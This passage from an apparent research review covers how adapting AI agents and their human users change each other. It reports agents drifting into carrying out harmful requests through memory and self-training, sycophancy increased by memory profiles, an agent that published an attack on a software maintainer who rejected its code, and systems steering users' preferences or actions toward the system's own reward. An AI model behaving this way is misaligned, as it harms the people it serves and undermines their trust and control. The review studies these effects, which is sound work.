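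The order of an agent's steps can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that rearranges these steps to improve results on coding problems. After 20 rounds, the best arrangement generated three answers and combined them. The combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most dangerous one when the request was harmful.

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied a good habit that agents lose through experience. Their agents could solve mathematics problems directly, for a 0.2-point penalty, or with a coding tool, for a 0.7-point penalty. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one. Before each test on hard problems,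 the agents worked through easy ones, and a record of their choices and rewards stayed in the prompt.

The table gives results from agents whose weights stayed fixed while their memory, workflow or history changed.

| Study | What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Notes from harmless web tasks | Harmful requests carried out | 37% | 51% |
| Shao and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Summaries of successful strategies | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
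| Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B | Workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Han, Xiong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B trained to use tools | Record of easy problems | Tool use on hard problems | 57.3% | 17.2% |
| Han, Xiong and colleagues, same model | Record of easy problems | Accuracy on hard problems | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The Qwen3-4B model in the last two rows had been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and tool use. The training changed its weights but ended before the five rounds of testing began. Qwen3-4B without that training also used the tool less over time, falling from 45.2 to 24.8 per cent, but its accuracy fell only from 54.8 to 50.3 per cent.

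The paper's figures look more like an uneven decline than the sudden change its title suggests. The trained model's tool use fell in every round, with the largest drop in the first. Its accuracy fell to 52.2 per cent, recovered to 55.4 and then fell again.

Experience can also strengthen the behaviour that developers want. Han, Xiong and colleagues had groups of eight agents play a game in which collusion was rewarded only if enough of them joined in. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes encouraged more collusion. With a threshold of six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often to nearly zero.

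Shao and colleagues also tested agents whose weights did change. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding tasks and trains itself on its attempts to solve them. Every model they tested this way became less safe, although the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, whereas the refund agent changed suddenly. The decline was also hard to reverse. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

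### How closely do these tests resemble real use?

Many of these experiments make the fault easier to find than it would be in ordinary use. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases by hand in which past success was linked to a bad action, such as reassuring a patient who needed urgent care. The seven models they tested gave unsafe responses 71.8 per cent of the time on average with these memories, and never without them. This shows that memory can cause the fault, but real memories are rarely so consistent. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of whether stored beliefs make models sycophantic, likewise uses memories containing clearly false or extreme views.

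Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested conditions closer to everyday use. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, sending 90 on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without a memory profile based on each student's chats. They measured how often the models avoided saying the person asking had done something wrong. With the profile, that rate rose by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

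The effect also appears with real conversations, but not in every model. Some of it may have little to do with the user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15 per cent more agreeable when given synthetic conversations instead of a participant's own. The study compared responses after two weeks and did not track changes over a longer period.

The OpenClaw tests are also realistic in that they used a real platform with its own memory system. A public case involved OpenClaw too, but its cause is unclear. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the Matplotlib software library, after he rejected its code. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the agent was active for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in. He considers two possible explanations, that its operator told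 it to retaliate or that it rewrote its own goals, which were harmless at first. The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he had also switched the agent between several models. Because switching models changes the weights, the case can't show what memory did by itself, even if the agent did rewrite its goals.

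### When should memory change an answer?

When a user mentions that she is vegetarian and the assistant starts suggesting different recipes, its memory is working as intended. The assistant's behaviour has changed, but in a way she wants. Counting changed answers would not distinguish this from flattering her because her profile records that she is anxious.

Memory can also correct mistakes. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested models that first answered incorrectly and then received stored conversations containing the right information. The models switched to the correct answer in 72 to 87 per cent of cases on moral questions and 38 to 43 per cent on scientific ones. Making a model ignore its memory would therefore prevent useful corrections as well as harmful changes.

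One way to isolate the harmful part is to compare two kinds of memory. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often agents choose worse tool settings with biased memories, then subtracts how often they do so with neutral ones. If the rates were 30 and 12 per cent, the biased content would account for 18 percentage points. This works when researchers know in advance which choice is worse, but they rarely know that for advice on a family dispute or a career.

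For those questions, someone has to judge whether the remembered fact is relevant. Fang and colleagues give the example of a workplace dispute, in which a model should not switch from discussing legal risk to offering emotional support just because the user is young. Disability, which was among the attributes that changed reasoning most, is harder to judge because it might affect a person's legal rights in a real dispute. Annotators removed questions where an attribute seemed relevant, which made up 13 per cent of the data, but people can reasonably disagree about the rest. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a high drift score as a reason to examine an answer more closely, not as direct evidence of harm.

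## How does an adapting assistant change the person who uses it?

After a year of working with an assistant, a doctor may be less skilled at doing the task alone. She may also rely on the assistant more, checking its suggestions less often. She may form a picture, possibly a wrong one, of which cases it handles well. Her beliefs and preferences may change too, so that she comes to share its judgements or want different things. One change can happen without the others. A doctor who accepts every suggestion may still be able to do the job alone, and one who has lost some skill may not know it.

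Most of the evidence comes from studies in which the assistant did not learn from the participants. It shows how people adjust to a model, but not what happens when the model also adjusts to them.

### Skill

Researchers measure a person's skill by testing them without the assistant. A muscle interface doesn't work without a decoder, so researchers can instead hold the decoder fixed while they test the person's motor skill.

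Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen and that switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the introduction with unassisted ones from the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations with the software in place.

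Unassisted detection fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, even though each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study was observational, so the two periods may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later unassisted patients had a median age of 59, down from 62, and adenomas are less common in younger people. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged but could not remove the effect of unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.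 Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

The study's detection rate with AI is especially hard to interpret. Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than doctors without AI had achieved in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unassisted detection has already fallen. But fewer adenomas among the later patients would also explain the lower rate. The number of advanced adenomas found per unassisted examination hardly changed, from 0.062 in the first period to 0.063 in the second.

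In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a similar tool. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the growth was.

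| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection with AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later detection without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Timing of the later test | While AI was in use on other days | After AI was removed | After AI was removed |

Unassisted detection did not change significantly in either Norwegian group. Among the experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse. But the study was too small to rule out a substantial loss, since the experienced group's confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and the extra practice they gained during the study could have hidden a loss.

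The difference in timing may explain the conflicting results. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling could fade once the software is gone. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline, though the doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a "reassuring signal". The colonoscopy studies give some reason to suspect a loss of performance while doctors are using AI, but they don't show that it lasts.

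### Reliance

Reliance is how readily a person acts on an assistant's output. A simple way to measure it is to ask for the person's own answer, show them the assistant's, and see whether they switch.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed groups of 50 people 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. When an AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 32.7 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent when another person disagreed. With the labels swapped, they switched 31.8 per cent of the time to human answers presented as an AI's, but only 16.8 per cent of the time to AI answers presented as a human's. The label therefore affected reliance more than the answers did.

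A switching rate doesn't show whether the person was right to switch. Suppose an assistant is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two users each accept 80 of its answers. One accepts all the correct answers, while the other accepts answers at random and ends up with about 64 correct ones and 16 wrong ones. Researchers have to count acceptances of correct and incorrect answers separately to tell these users apart.

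While an assistant is working well, even careful observation may not show how it has changed the person who uses it. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) gives the example of a factory worker who no longer looks up when a robot approaches. She may have become used to a reliable machine, or she may have stopped paying attention, and an observer can tell which only when the robot does something unusual.

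The Polish results could also reflect reliance on the software rather than a loss of skill. A doctor who is used to seeing suspicious growths marked on the screen may search less actively when the software is off. Budzyń and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that doctors become less motivated and less focused without assistance. They cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using AI during colonoscopy, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If this explanation is right, performance might recover quickly once doctors know they will be working without the software.

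It is unclear how long a change in reliance lasts. Glickman and Sharot measured switching over 300 judgements, which can show a habit forming but not whether it would remain after a month without the assistant.

### The user's picture of the assistant

Reliance depends partly on what a person thinks the assistant does well. Researchers can measure this picture by asking people how much they trust an answer before they see it. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were going from left to right. They then divided the weight of a joint answer between themselves and an algorithm whose estimate was still hidden:

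joint answer = w × own answer + (1 − w) × algorithm's answer

If someone estimated 53 per cent, gave that estimate a weight of 0.4, and the algorithm then answered 73 per cent, the joint answer was 65 per cent. Participants couldn't judge the particular answer, so they based the weight on what they had concluded about the algorithm from earlier rounds.

Each participant worked with three algorithms. One was always correct, one gave estimates about 25 points too high on average, and one made large random errors. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but both had shifted participants' estimates by equal amounts. People's reports of how an assistant has affected them are therefore poor evidence of its effect.

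Research in Moghaddam and Alipour's review found that people are bad at choosing which tasks to hand to an AI because they don't know enough about their own abilities, while an AI is good at choosing which tasks to pass to a human. Other work in the review found that describing an AI's general behaviour to people helps them rely on it more selectively.

A user's understanding of what an assistant does well can become outdated when the assistant changes. A programmer may learn over several months that her assistant is good at writing tests and bad at database code. If an update reverses this, she may keep checking the database code when the tests now need more checking.

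### Beliefs

To measure a change in someone's beliefs, researchers need the person to judge each case before the assistant gives its view. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the person has learned the assistant's bias or is copying its answer. Glickman and Sharot therefore recorded each participant's first answer as well as any later change to it.

In their experiment with faces, "more sad" was the correct answer for exactly half of the sets, but the first 50 participants chose it 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65 per cent of new sets. A new group of 50 people, who chose "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time when working alone, then made 300 judgements and saw the model's answer after each one. The answers they gave before seeing the model's were "more sad" 50.7 per cent of the time in the first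 50 judgements and 61.4 per cent in the last 50. When participants saw other people's answers instead of the model's, their own judgements did not become significantly more biased.

The model exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training it on labels that were correct except for a 3-point bias towards "more sad", and the model reproduced that bias. When the labels were random with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If the faces don't help predict the label, a model makes the fewest errors by always choosing the more common label. Assistants that learn from thumbs-up ratings and clicks could exaggerate biases in the same way, because those signals are also noisy.

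The dots experiment produced a smaller shift. Participants overestimated rightward movement by 0.6 points when working alone and by 2.7 points while working with the biased algorithm. In a follow-up, 50 people who worked only with that algorithm overestimated by 5.0 points. An accurate algorithm reduced the average size of participants' errors from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85 per cent showed White men. A hundred people picked who was most likely to be a financial manager from six photographs of people of different races and sexes, before and after looking at some of the generated pictures. They picked the White man 32.4 per cent of the time before and 38.2 per cent after. A control group that looked at abstract patterns instead went from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent.

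The study had 1,401 participants across all its experiments, and several follow-ups repeated the main effects. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that simulated AI bias increased people's stereotyping in several samples of English-speaking adults. It used a different task from the faces and dots experiments, so it supports the general finding but doesn't replicate those experiments.

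The faces experiment also covers only one round of the feedback loop. A biased model learned from one group of people and influenced another, but nobody retrained the model on the second group's answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether the bias would keep growing or level off with further rounds.

Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the shift lasts. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes some evidence from a simulated medical-diagnosis task by Vicente and Matute. People who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic errors after the assistance ended, even though they could do the task well without help and the AI's mistakes were noticeable. The newer paper found that warning people about AI error reduces this effect.

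An AI chatbot might reinforce a user's beliefs over long periods because it can respond to what the user already thinks. Dohnány and colleagues propose that psychological harm can arise through "bidirectional belief amplification", in which a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases strengthen each other over extended conversations. Testing this directly would require measuring both the chatbot and the user as the conversations continue.

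### Preferences

Preferences are harder to assess than beliefs about faces or dots because there is no correct answer to compare them with. Researchers can record what people choose before and after using an assistant, but they still have to decide whether a change was an improvement.

Flattering assistants may change what users want from them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. According to a summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, flattering responses made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, while increasing their trust in the AI and preference for it. Someone who comes to prefer flattery will probably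 rate it higher, and a developer may then train the next version on those ratings.

A system can win more approval by changing a user's preferences, even if nobody intended it to. Suppose an assistant writes 100 news summaries a week and can make them calm or angry. At first, the user approves of 60 per cent of calm summaries and 40 per cent of angry ones. But a week of angry summaries changes her taste, and she then approves of 90 per cent of angry ones and only 30 per cent of calm ones.

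Calm summaries earn 60 approvals a week, or 120 over two weeks. Angry summaries earn 40 in the first week and 90 in the second, or 130 in total. A system that maximizes only the current week's approvals will choose calm summaries. One that also counts next week's approvals can earn more by giving the user something she dislikes until she learns to like it. If an approval next week counts for a fraction γ of one this week, angry summaries lose 20 approvals now and gain the equivalent of 30γ later, so they earn more overall whenever γ is above two-thirds.

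An assistant trained only on immediate approval may still learn to change its user in ways that win more approval later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) explains how this can happen. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change, caused by a system's own outputs, in the data the system encounters, such as a change in a news reader's taste. In the paper's simulations, algorithms trained for immediate reward could still learn to sacrifice it for later reward when an outer process repeatedly copied the best performers.

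A product test could have the same effect on the news assistant. Suppose a developer gives one group of users the calm version and another the angry version, then keeps the one with more approvals after two weeks. The angry version wins 130 to 120, although neither version was trained to plan ahead. Krueger and colleagues propose moving the algorithms between environments so that no algorithm benefits from changes it caused. If the developer swaps the two groups after the first week, the angry version earns 40 + 40 = 80 approvals and the calm one earns 60 + 30 = 90. The calm version now wins, but each group has had a week of angry summaries, so the test has still changed every user's taste.

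Pedreschi and colleagues (2025) describe the wider process as coevolution, in which people's choices provide training data for models, and the models then shape people's later preferences. This can happen without any incentive to change people, but when there is one, training may favour the outputs that change them most. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned from simulated users, so it doesn't show how often this happens with real ones.

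People often want to be influenced. A music student may find jazz unpleasant at first and love it a year later because her teacher kept playing it. She would have rated the early lessons poorly, but few people would say the teacher had manipulated her. An assistant forbidden to change its users' preferences could not teach this way.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this difficulty mathematically. Standard methods assume that the user's reward function, which assigns a value to each outcome, stays the same. The paper's model lets it change over time, including in response to the AI's actions. Someone then has to decide which version of the user's preferences should count. Two weeks of calm summaries beat two weeks of angry ones by 120 approvals to 80 under the news reader's original taste, but lose by 60 to 180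 under her later taste.

Judging the assistant's influence by the user's original preferences would protect the news reader but rule out the jazz lessons, while judging it by the later preferences would allow the influence in both cases. A developer could require the user to approve of the change both before and after it happens, but the student may not know enough about jazz to approve in advance. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of how an AI should serve a person whose preferences can change. They find that every one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious, and conclude that there may be no straightforward solution.

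### How often researchers study both sides

Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed 50 studies of human–AI collaboration, selected from 124 candidates, and looked for evidence that the person or the AI adapted to the other. Neither adapted in 23 of the studies. Only the AI adapted in 8, only the person in 12, and both in 7.

Only 11 of the 50 works observed people beyond a single episode. The other 39 could not have detected a loss of skill that develops over months, or shown whether a change in belief lasts until the next session. The reviewed works also rarely specify how developers check an adaptation before deploying it, or how they withdraw it.

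These counts describe the selected works, not the whole field. Moghaddam and Alipour aimed to cover the range of mechanisms rather than every study, and stopped searching when new papers no longer added categories to their classification. They also included only work in English. Still, it is striking that nearly half of the works they selected had no adaptation on either side, since they were looking specifically for adaptive collaboration.

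## What happens when user and model learn at the same time?

Simultaneous change in user and model is easiest to follow in a muscle-controlled cursor, which three numbers can describe. The user contracts a muscle with effort u, the electrodes receive a signal of strength s per unit of effort, and the decoder multiplies that signal by a gain D. The cursor therefore moves at speed s × D × u, and the user wants a speed of 1.

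At the start, the signal (s), the decoder gain (D) and the user's effort (u) are all 1. Then the electrodes dry out, the signal halves and the cursor slows to 0.5. The decoder adapts by raising D to 2, which brings the speed back to 1. The next morning someone fits fresh electrodes, the signal recovers and the cursor speeds up to 2. This time the user adapts by cutting her effort to 0.5, and the speed returns to 1.

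The signal and the speed are back where they began, but D has gone from 1 to 2 and u from 1 to 0.5. If the user had pushed harder when the signal weakened, and the decoder had adapted when it recovered, they would have ended at D = 0.5 and u = 2. The end state depends on who adapted to which disturbance. A record of cursor speed would look the same at the end of both cases, although the user in the second works four times as hard. If an engineer restored the original decoder in the first case, the user's cursor would move at half speed.

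### When both correct the same error

In that example the user and the decoder took turns. Suppose instead that they adapt at the same moment, with the signal steady at s = 1. The error is e = D × u − 1, and each of them reduces the squared error by gradient descent, which means changing a number in the direction that lowers the cost, by an amount proportional to the slope. The slope of e² is 2eu with respect to D and 2eD with respect to u. If the decoder's step size is a and the user's is b, one update gives:

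new D = D − 2a × e × u

new u = u − 2b × e × D

Near D = u = 1, D changes by about −2ae and u by about −2be. For small changes, the product D × u changes by roughly the sum of the two, so:

new error ≈ (1 − 2(a + b)) × old error

If a and b are both 0.6, each side corrects 120 per cent of the error at each update. When only one side learns, each update multiplies the error by 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, so an error of 0.1 becomes −0.02 and then 0.004, a small overshoot that soon disappears. When both learn, they correct 240 per cent of the error between them, so each update multiplies it by 1 − 2.4, or −1.4. The same error of 0.1 then grows to −0.14, 0.20 and −0.27.

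The error shrinks only if a + b is between 0 and 1, and it vanishes in one step when the sum is 0.5. A developer who tests a decoder on recorded signals, with no user reacting to it, would therefore choose a = 0.5. But the developer can't set b, the rate at which a real user adapts. If b is 0.4, each update multiplies the error by −0.8, so the cursor swings between too fast and too slow for a long time. If b is 0.6, the swings grow.

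*Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control* (Madduri, Burden and Orsborn, 2023) reviews models and experiments that indicate the decoder's learning rate has to suit the user's. In one experiment, people struggled to control an interface driven by body movements when it adapted rapidly. One weakness the review points out is that such models often assume the user is an ideal learner who is always trying.

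Performance can also improve while user and model are both learning. In *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*, Merel, Fox and colleagues (2013) found this when they simulated a user's neural signals and a decoder adapting to each other.

### Why the pair can keep moving after performance settles

At D = 2 and u = 0.5 the error is zero, so neither side adapts further. The same is true of every pair whose product is 1, but some of these pairs are less safe than others. Near any of them, a small error is multiplied by 1 − 2(au² + bD²). With a = b = 0.3, this factor is −0.2 at the original pair, D = u = 1, and −1.55 at D = 2, u = 0.5. The adaptations therefore left performance unchanged but made the combination of user and model unstable. With a high gain, a small change in effort moves the cursor a long way, so a user who corrects herself as she always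 did will now overcorrect.

One remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large values to the quantity a learner reduces. In Madduri (2024), *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, the decoder reduces the squared error plus λD², and the user reduces the squared error plus λu², where λu² represents the user's dislike of effort. When λ is the same for both and lies between 0 and 1, D and u can settle at the same value, either √(1 − λ) or −√(1 − λ). If λ is 0.1, D and u settle at about 0.95 and the cursor runs 10 per cent slow. The penalty reduces accuracy somewhat but gives D and u definite values to return to.

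Recovery from a small disturbance can be slow. With λ = 0.1 and a = b = 0.1, a disturbance that changes the cursor's speed halves in fewer than two updates, but one that raises D and lowers u by the same amount, leaving the speed almost unchanged, takes about 17. Performance can therefore look settled long before the user and the decoder stop changing.

### Where play settles when the goals differ

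So far, the user and the decoder have had the same target cursor speed. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another, also covers learners with different goals. Each player's cost depends on both players' actions, but each player controls only its own. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player could lower its own cost by changing its action alone. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, chooses the action that minimizes its cost, taking into account how the other player, the follower, will respond.

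Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested which of these outcomes people reach with an adapting machine. They ran three online experiments with 20 people in each. A participant moved a mouse or finger sideways to set a number h, while a program set a number m that she couldn't see. A bar on the screen showed her cost, and her instructions were to keep it as small as possible. The two costs were:

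person: ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine: ½m² + h² − hm

The person's cost is zero at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, but she does not control m. The machine's cost is zero when both numbers are zero. For any given m, her best choice is h = m/3 − 2/15. For any given h, the machine's best choice is m = h. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium. If the machine always sets m equal to h, she does better by moving h to 0.2, where the bar is shorter. The point h = m = 0.2 is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader.

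In the first experiment, the program repeatedly closed a fraction of the gap between m and h. Chasnov and colleagues tried seven fractions, from 0 to 1, in 40-second trials. People's choices clustered around the Nash equilibrium at the slowest setting and around the Stackelberg equilibrium at the fastest. At the slowest setting, a fraction of 0 left m fixed at −0.2 and only the person was adapting, so it is a weak test of two learners. But the shift between the two settings shows that how fast a machine adapts can affect where a pair settles, as well as whether it settles.

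It also shows a limit of the stability calculation above. Chasnov and colleagues note that if people had also been using gradient descent, changing the machine's speed would not have moved the points where the pair could rest. People were evidently responding to the way m followed them. They needn't have understood this, because if m immediately copied a participant's every movement, the participant would find that the bar was shortest at 0.2.

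In the second experiment, the program estimated how people responded to it. It ran 20-second trials in pairs and added a constant to its own action in one trial of each pair. The change in the person's action (h) divided by the change in the program's action (m) gave an estimate of the person's response. The program then adopted the rule that would minimise its cost if that estimate were right. People adapted to the new rule, so the program estimated again, ten times in all. In theory, this process ends at a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, where each side's estimate of the other is correct and each responds as well as it can. The slopes of the response rules moved significantly towards this equilibrium, but the shift in the actions was not statistically significant. The extra modelling helped the person but raised the program's own cost.

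The third experiment used a cruder method, which did not estimate what the person wanted, and got a very different result. The program set m = L × h, starting from L = 1, and tried two slightly different values of L in each pair of trials. It then compared the values of its own cost function and moved L in the direction that gave the lower one.

This works because the position that makes the bar shortest depends on L. At L = 1 it is h = 0.2, at L = 0.7 it is about 0.09, and at L = 5/11 it is exactly 0, where m is also 0 and the machine's cost is at its minimum. The participant does her best at every stage and still ends up where the machine's cost is lowest. After ten rounds, the machine's costs were not significantly different from that minimum, although L had not quite reached its theoretical value.

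| Machine's rule | Play moved towards | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold m at −0.2 | Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copy h at once | Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Estimate the person's response | Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Try two slopes and move towards the cheaper | Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

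The costs in the table come from putting each theoretical point into the two formulas, and actual play scattered around these points. Steering raised the person's cost by a fifth compared with a machine that copied her, though she was still better off than at the Nash equilibrium. The size of the harm depends entirely on the formulas the researchers chose. The more general result is that a machine could steer people using only its own cost and two variants of its behaviour.

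### An adapting decoder with real users

*Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, by Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues, applies the theory to a muscle-controlled cursor. Gillam (2026) reports in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* that *Nature Machine Intelligence* has published the work. Meta Reality Labs Research helped fund it, and Amy Orsborn, a senior author, is a scientific adviser to Meta Reality Labs. Madduri's thesis describes the same experiment in detail.

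Fourteen volunteers, with an average age of 23 and no known movement disorder, tried to keep a cursor on a target that moved unpredictably around a screen. An array of 64 electrodes recorded the muscles of one forearm. The decoder, a table of 2 × 64 numbers, converted those signals into horizontal and vertical speed. Each trial lasted five minutes and started from random numbers, so participants had little control at first. The decoder then updated itself in two steps:

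1. It looked at the last 20 seconds and found the table D\* with the lowest cost. The cost was the squared difference between the cursor's velocity and the velocity that would have taken it to the target, plus λ times the sum of the squares of the numbers in the table.
2. It mixed that table with the current one: new D = α × old D + (1 − α) × D\*.

The slow decoder had α = 0.75, so it moved a quarter of the way to D\* at each update. The fast one had α = 0.25 and moved three-quarters of the way. If the best value for an entry is 1 and the current value is 0, the slow decoder reaches 0.25, 0.44 and 0.58 in three updates, and the fast one reaches 0.75, 0.94 and 0.98. Combining the two speeds with two penalties (λ = 100 and λ = 1,000) and two random starting tables for each person gave eight combinations. Each person completed all eight in random order, then all eight again.

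Orange, the French telecoms company, has published a short account of the study, which mentions 14 participants, 64 electrodes, an update every 20 seconds and users who changed less when the decoder was fast. Madduri's thesis supports these points, except that imprecise software made the updates come about every 18 seconds instead of the programmed 20. Both decoders updated equally often and the fast one took larger steps, although Orange's phrase "recalibration speed" could suggest that the fast one updated more often.

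**Learning rate.** Tracking improved over the five minutes, and significantly more with the slow decoder. Slower may not always be better, since α = 0.5 and α = 0.75 gave similar results in pilot tests and only α = 0.25 impaired control. An earlier experiment by Müller and colleagues, which Madduri cites, also found that performance was best when the decoder's learning rate stayed within a range.

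To measure how much the users changed, Madduri estimated an encoder for each person, a set of numbers relating what they see on the screen (the target's position and speed, and the cursor's errors in each) to their muscle activity. The estimated encoders could reconstruct the cursor's position reasonably well, accounting for 72 per cent of its variation. They changed less from the start to the end of a trial when the decoder adapted quickly, which Madduri reads as a sign that it may have adapted too quickly for users to keep up. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that such estimates reflect the user and decoder together and do not uniquely identify the user's adaptation.

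The fast decoder may also have tracked worse because it relies mainly on the latest 20 seconds, so a random burst of muscle activity in that window distorts it more. Madduri suggests this as a reason the slow decoder did better. If so, the fast decoder could have performed badly even with a user who never adapted. Comparing two rates can't show how much each cause contributed.

The evidence that people learned over the whole session is firmer. Errors halfway through and at the end of a trial were lower in the second set of eight trials than in the first, although both sets used the same settings. The decoder started again from random numbers in every trial, so the improvement probably came from the participants.

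A higher regularisation penalty made the numbers in the decoder smaller, as expected, and had no significant effect on how much tracking improved. But participants worked harder, with larger numbers in their estimated encoders. This is the trade-off between D and u from the opening example, observed in real people. A developer who judged the two settings only by tracking error would see no reason to prefer either, even though the higher penalty requires more effort from the user.

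Users did not fully make up for the weaker decoder under the high penalty, so the cursor moved more slowly. Madduri sorted participants by eye into three rough groups. Given a stronger decoder, some relaxed and kept the cursor at a similar speed, some kept up their effort and moved it faster, and the rest did a little of both. These differences may reflect personal preference, though 14 people are too few to establish types of user. They also suggest that users were minimising something more complicated than error plus effort.

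The simple model has two mirror-image resting points, one with D and u both positive and one with both negative, so it predicts that a different starting table could lead a user to reverse the relation between muscle and movement. No such reversal occurred in the experiment. The starting table had no significant effect on performance and only a subtle one on the final pairs of decoder and encoder. People probably come with habits that favour some movements over others. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that a pair's history determines where it ends, at least over five minutes with a decoder that is free to change everywhere.

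A later University of Washington thesis, *Feature Selection and Decoder Design for Closed-loop Neural Interface Learning* (2026), reports that the settings of an adapting decoder also affected how fast people learned a harder task that combined continuous tracking with discrete choices. The best setting may differ between interfaces. Many successful decoders for brain implants adapt quickly, and Madduri suggests that the beginners in her experiment may have learned at a different rate from the more experienced people and animals in implant studies.

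### From minutes with a cursor to months with a chat assistant

Overcorrection can happen in conversation too. Suppose a user finds her assistant's answers too long. The assistant stores a note that she prefers short ones, and on the same day she starts adding "in two sentences" to her questions. Either change alone would have been about right, but together they make the answers too short to be useful. Unlike the cursor user, she can say what went wrong, and she can correct it in one message by telling the assistant to forget the note.

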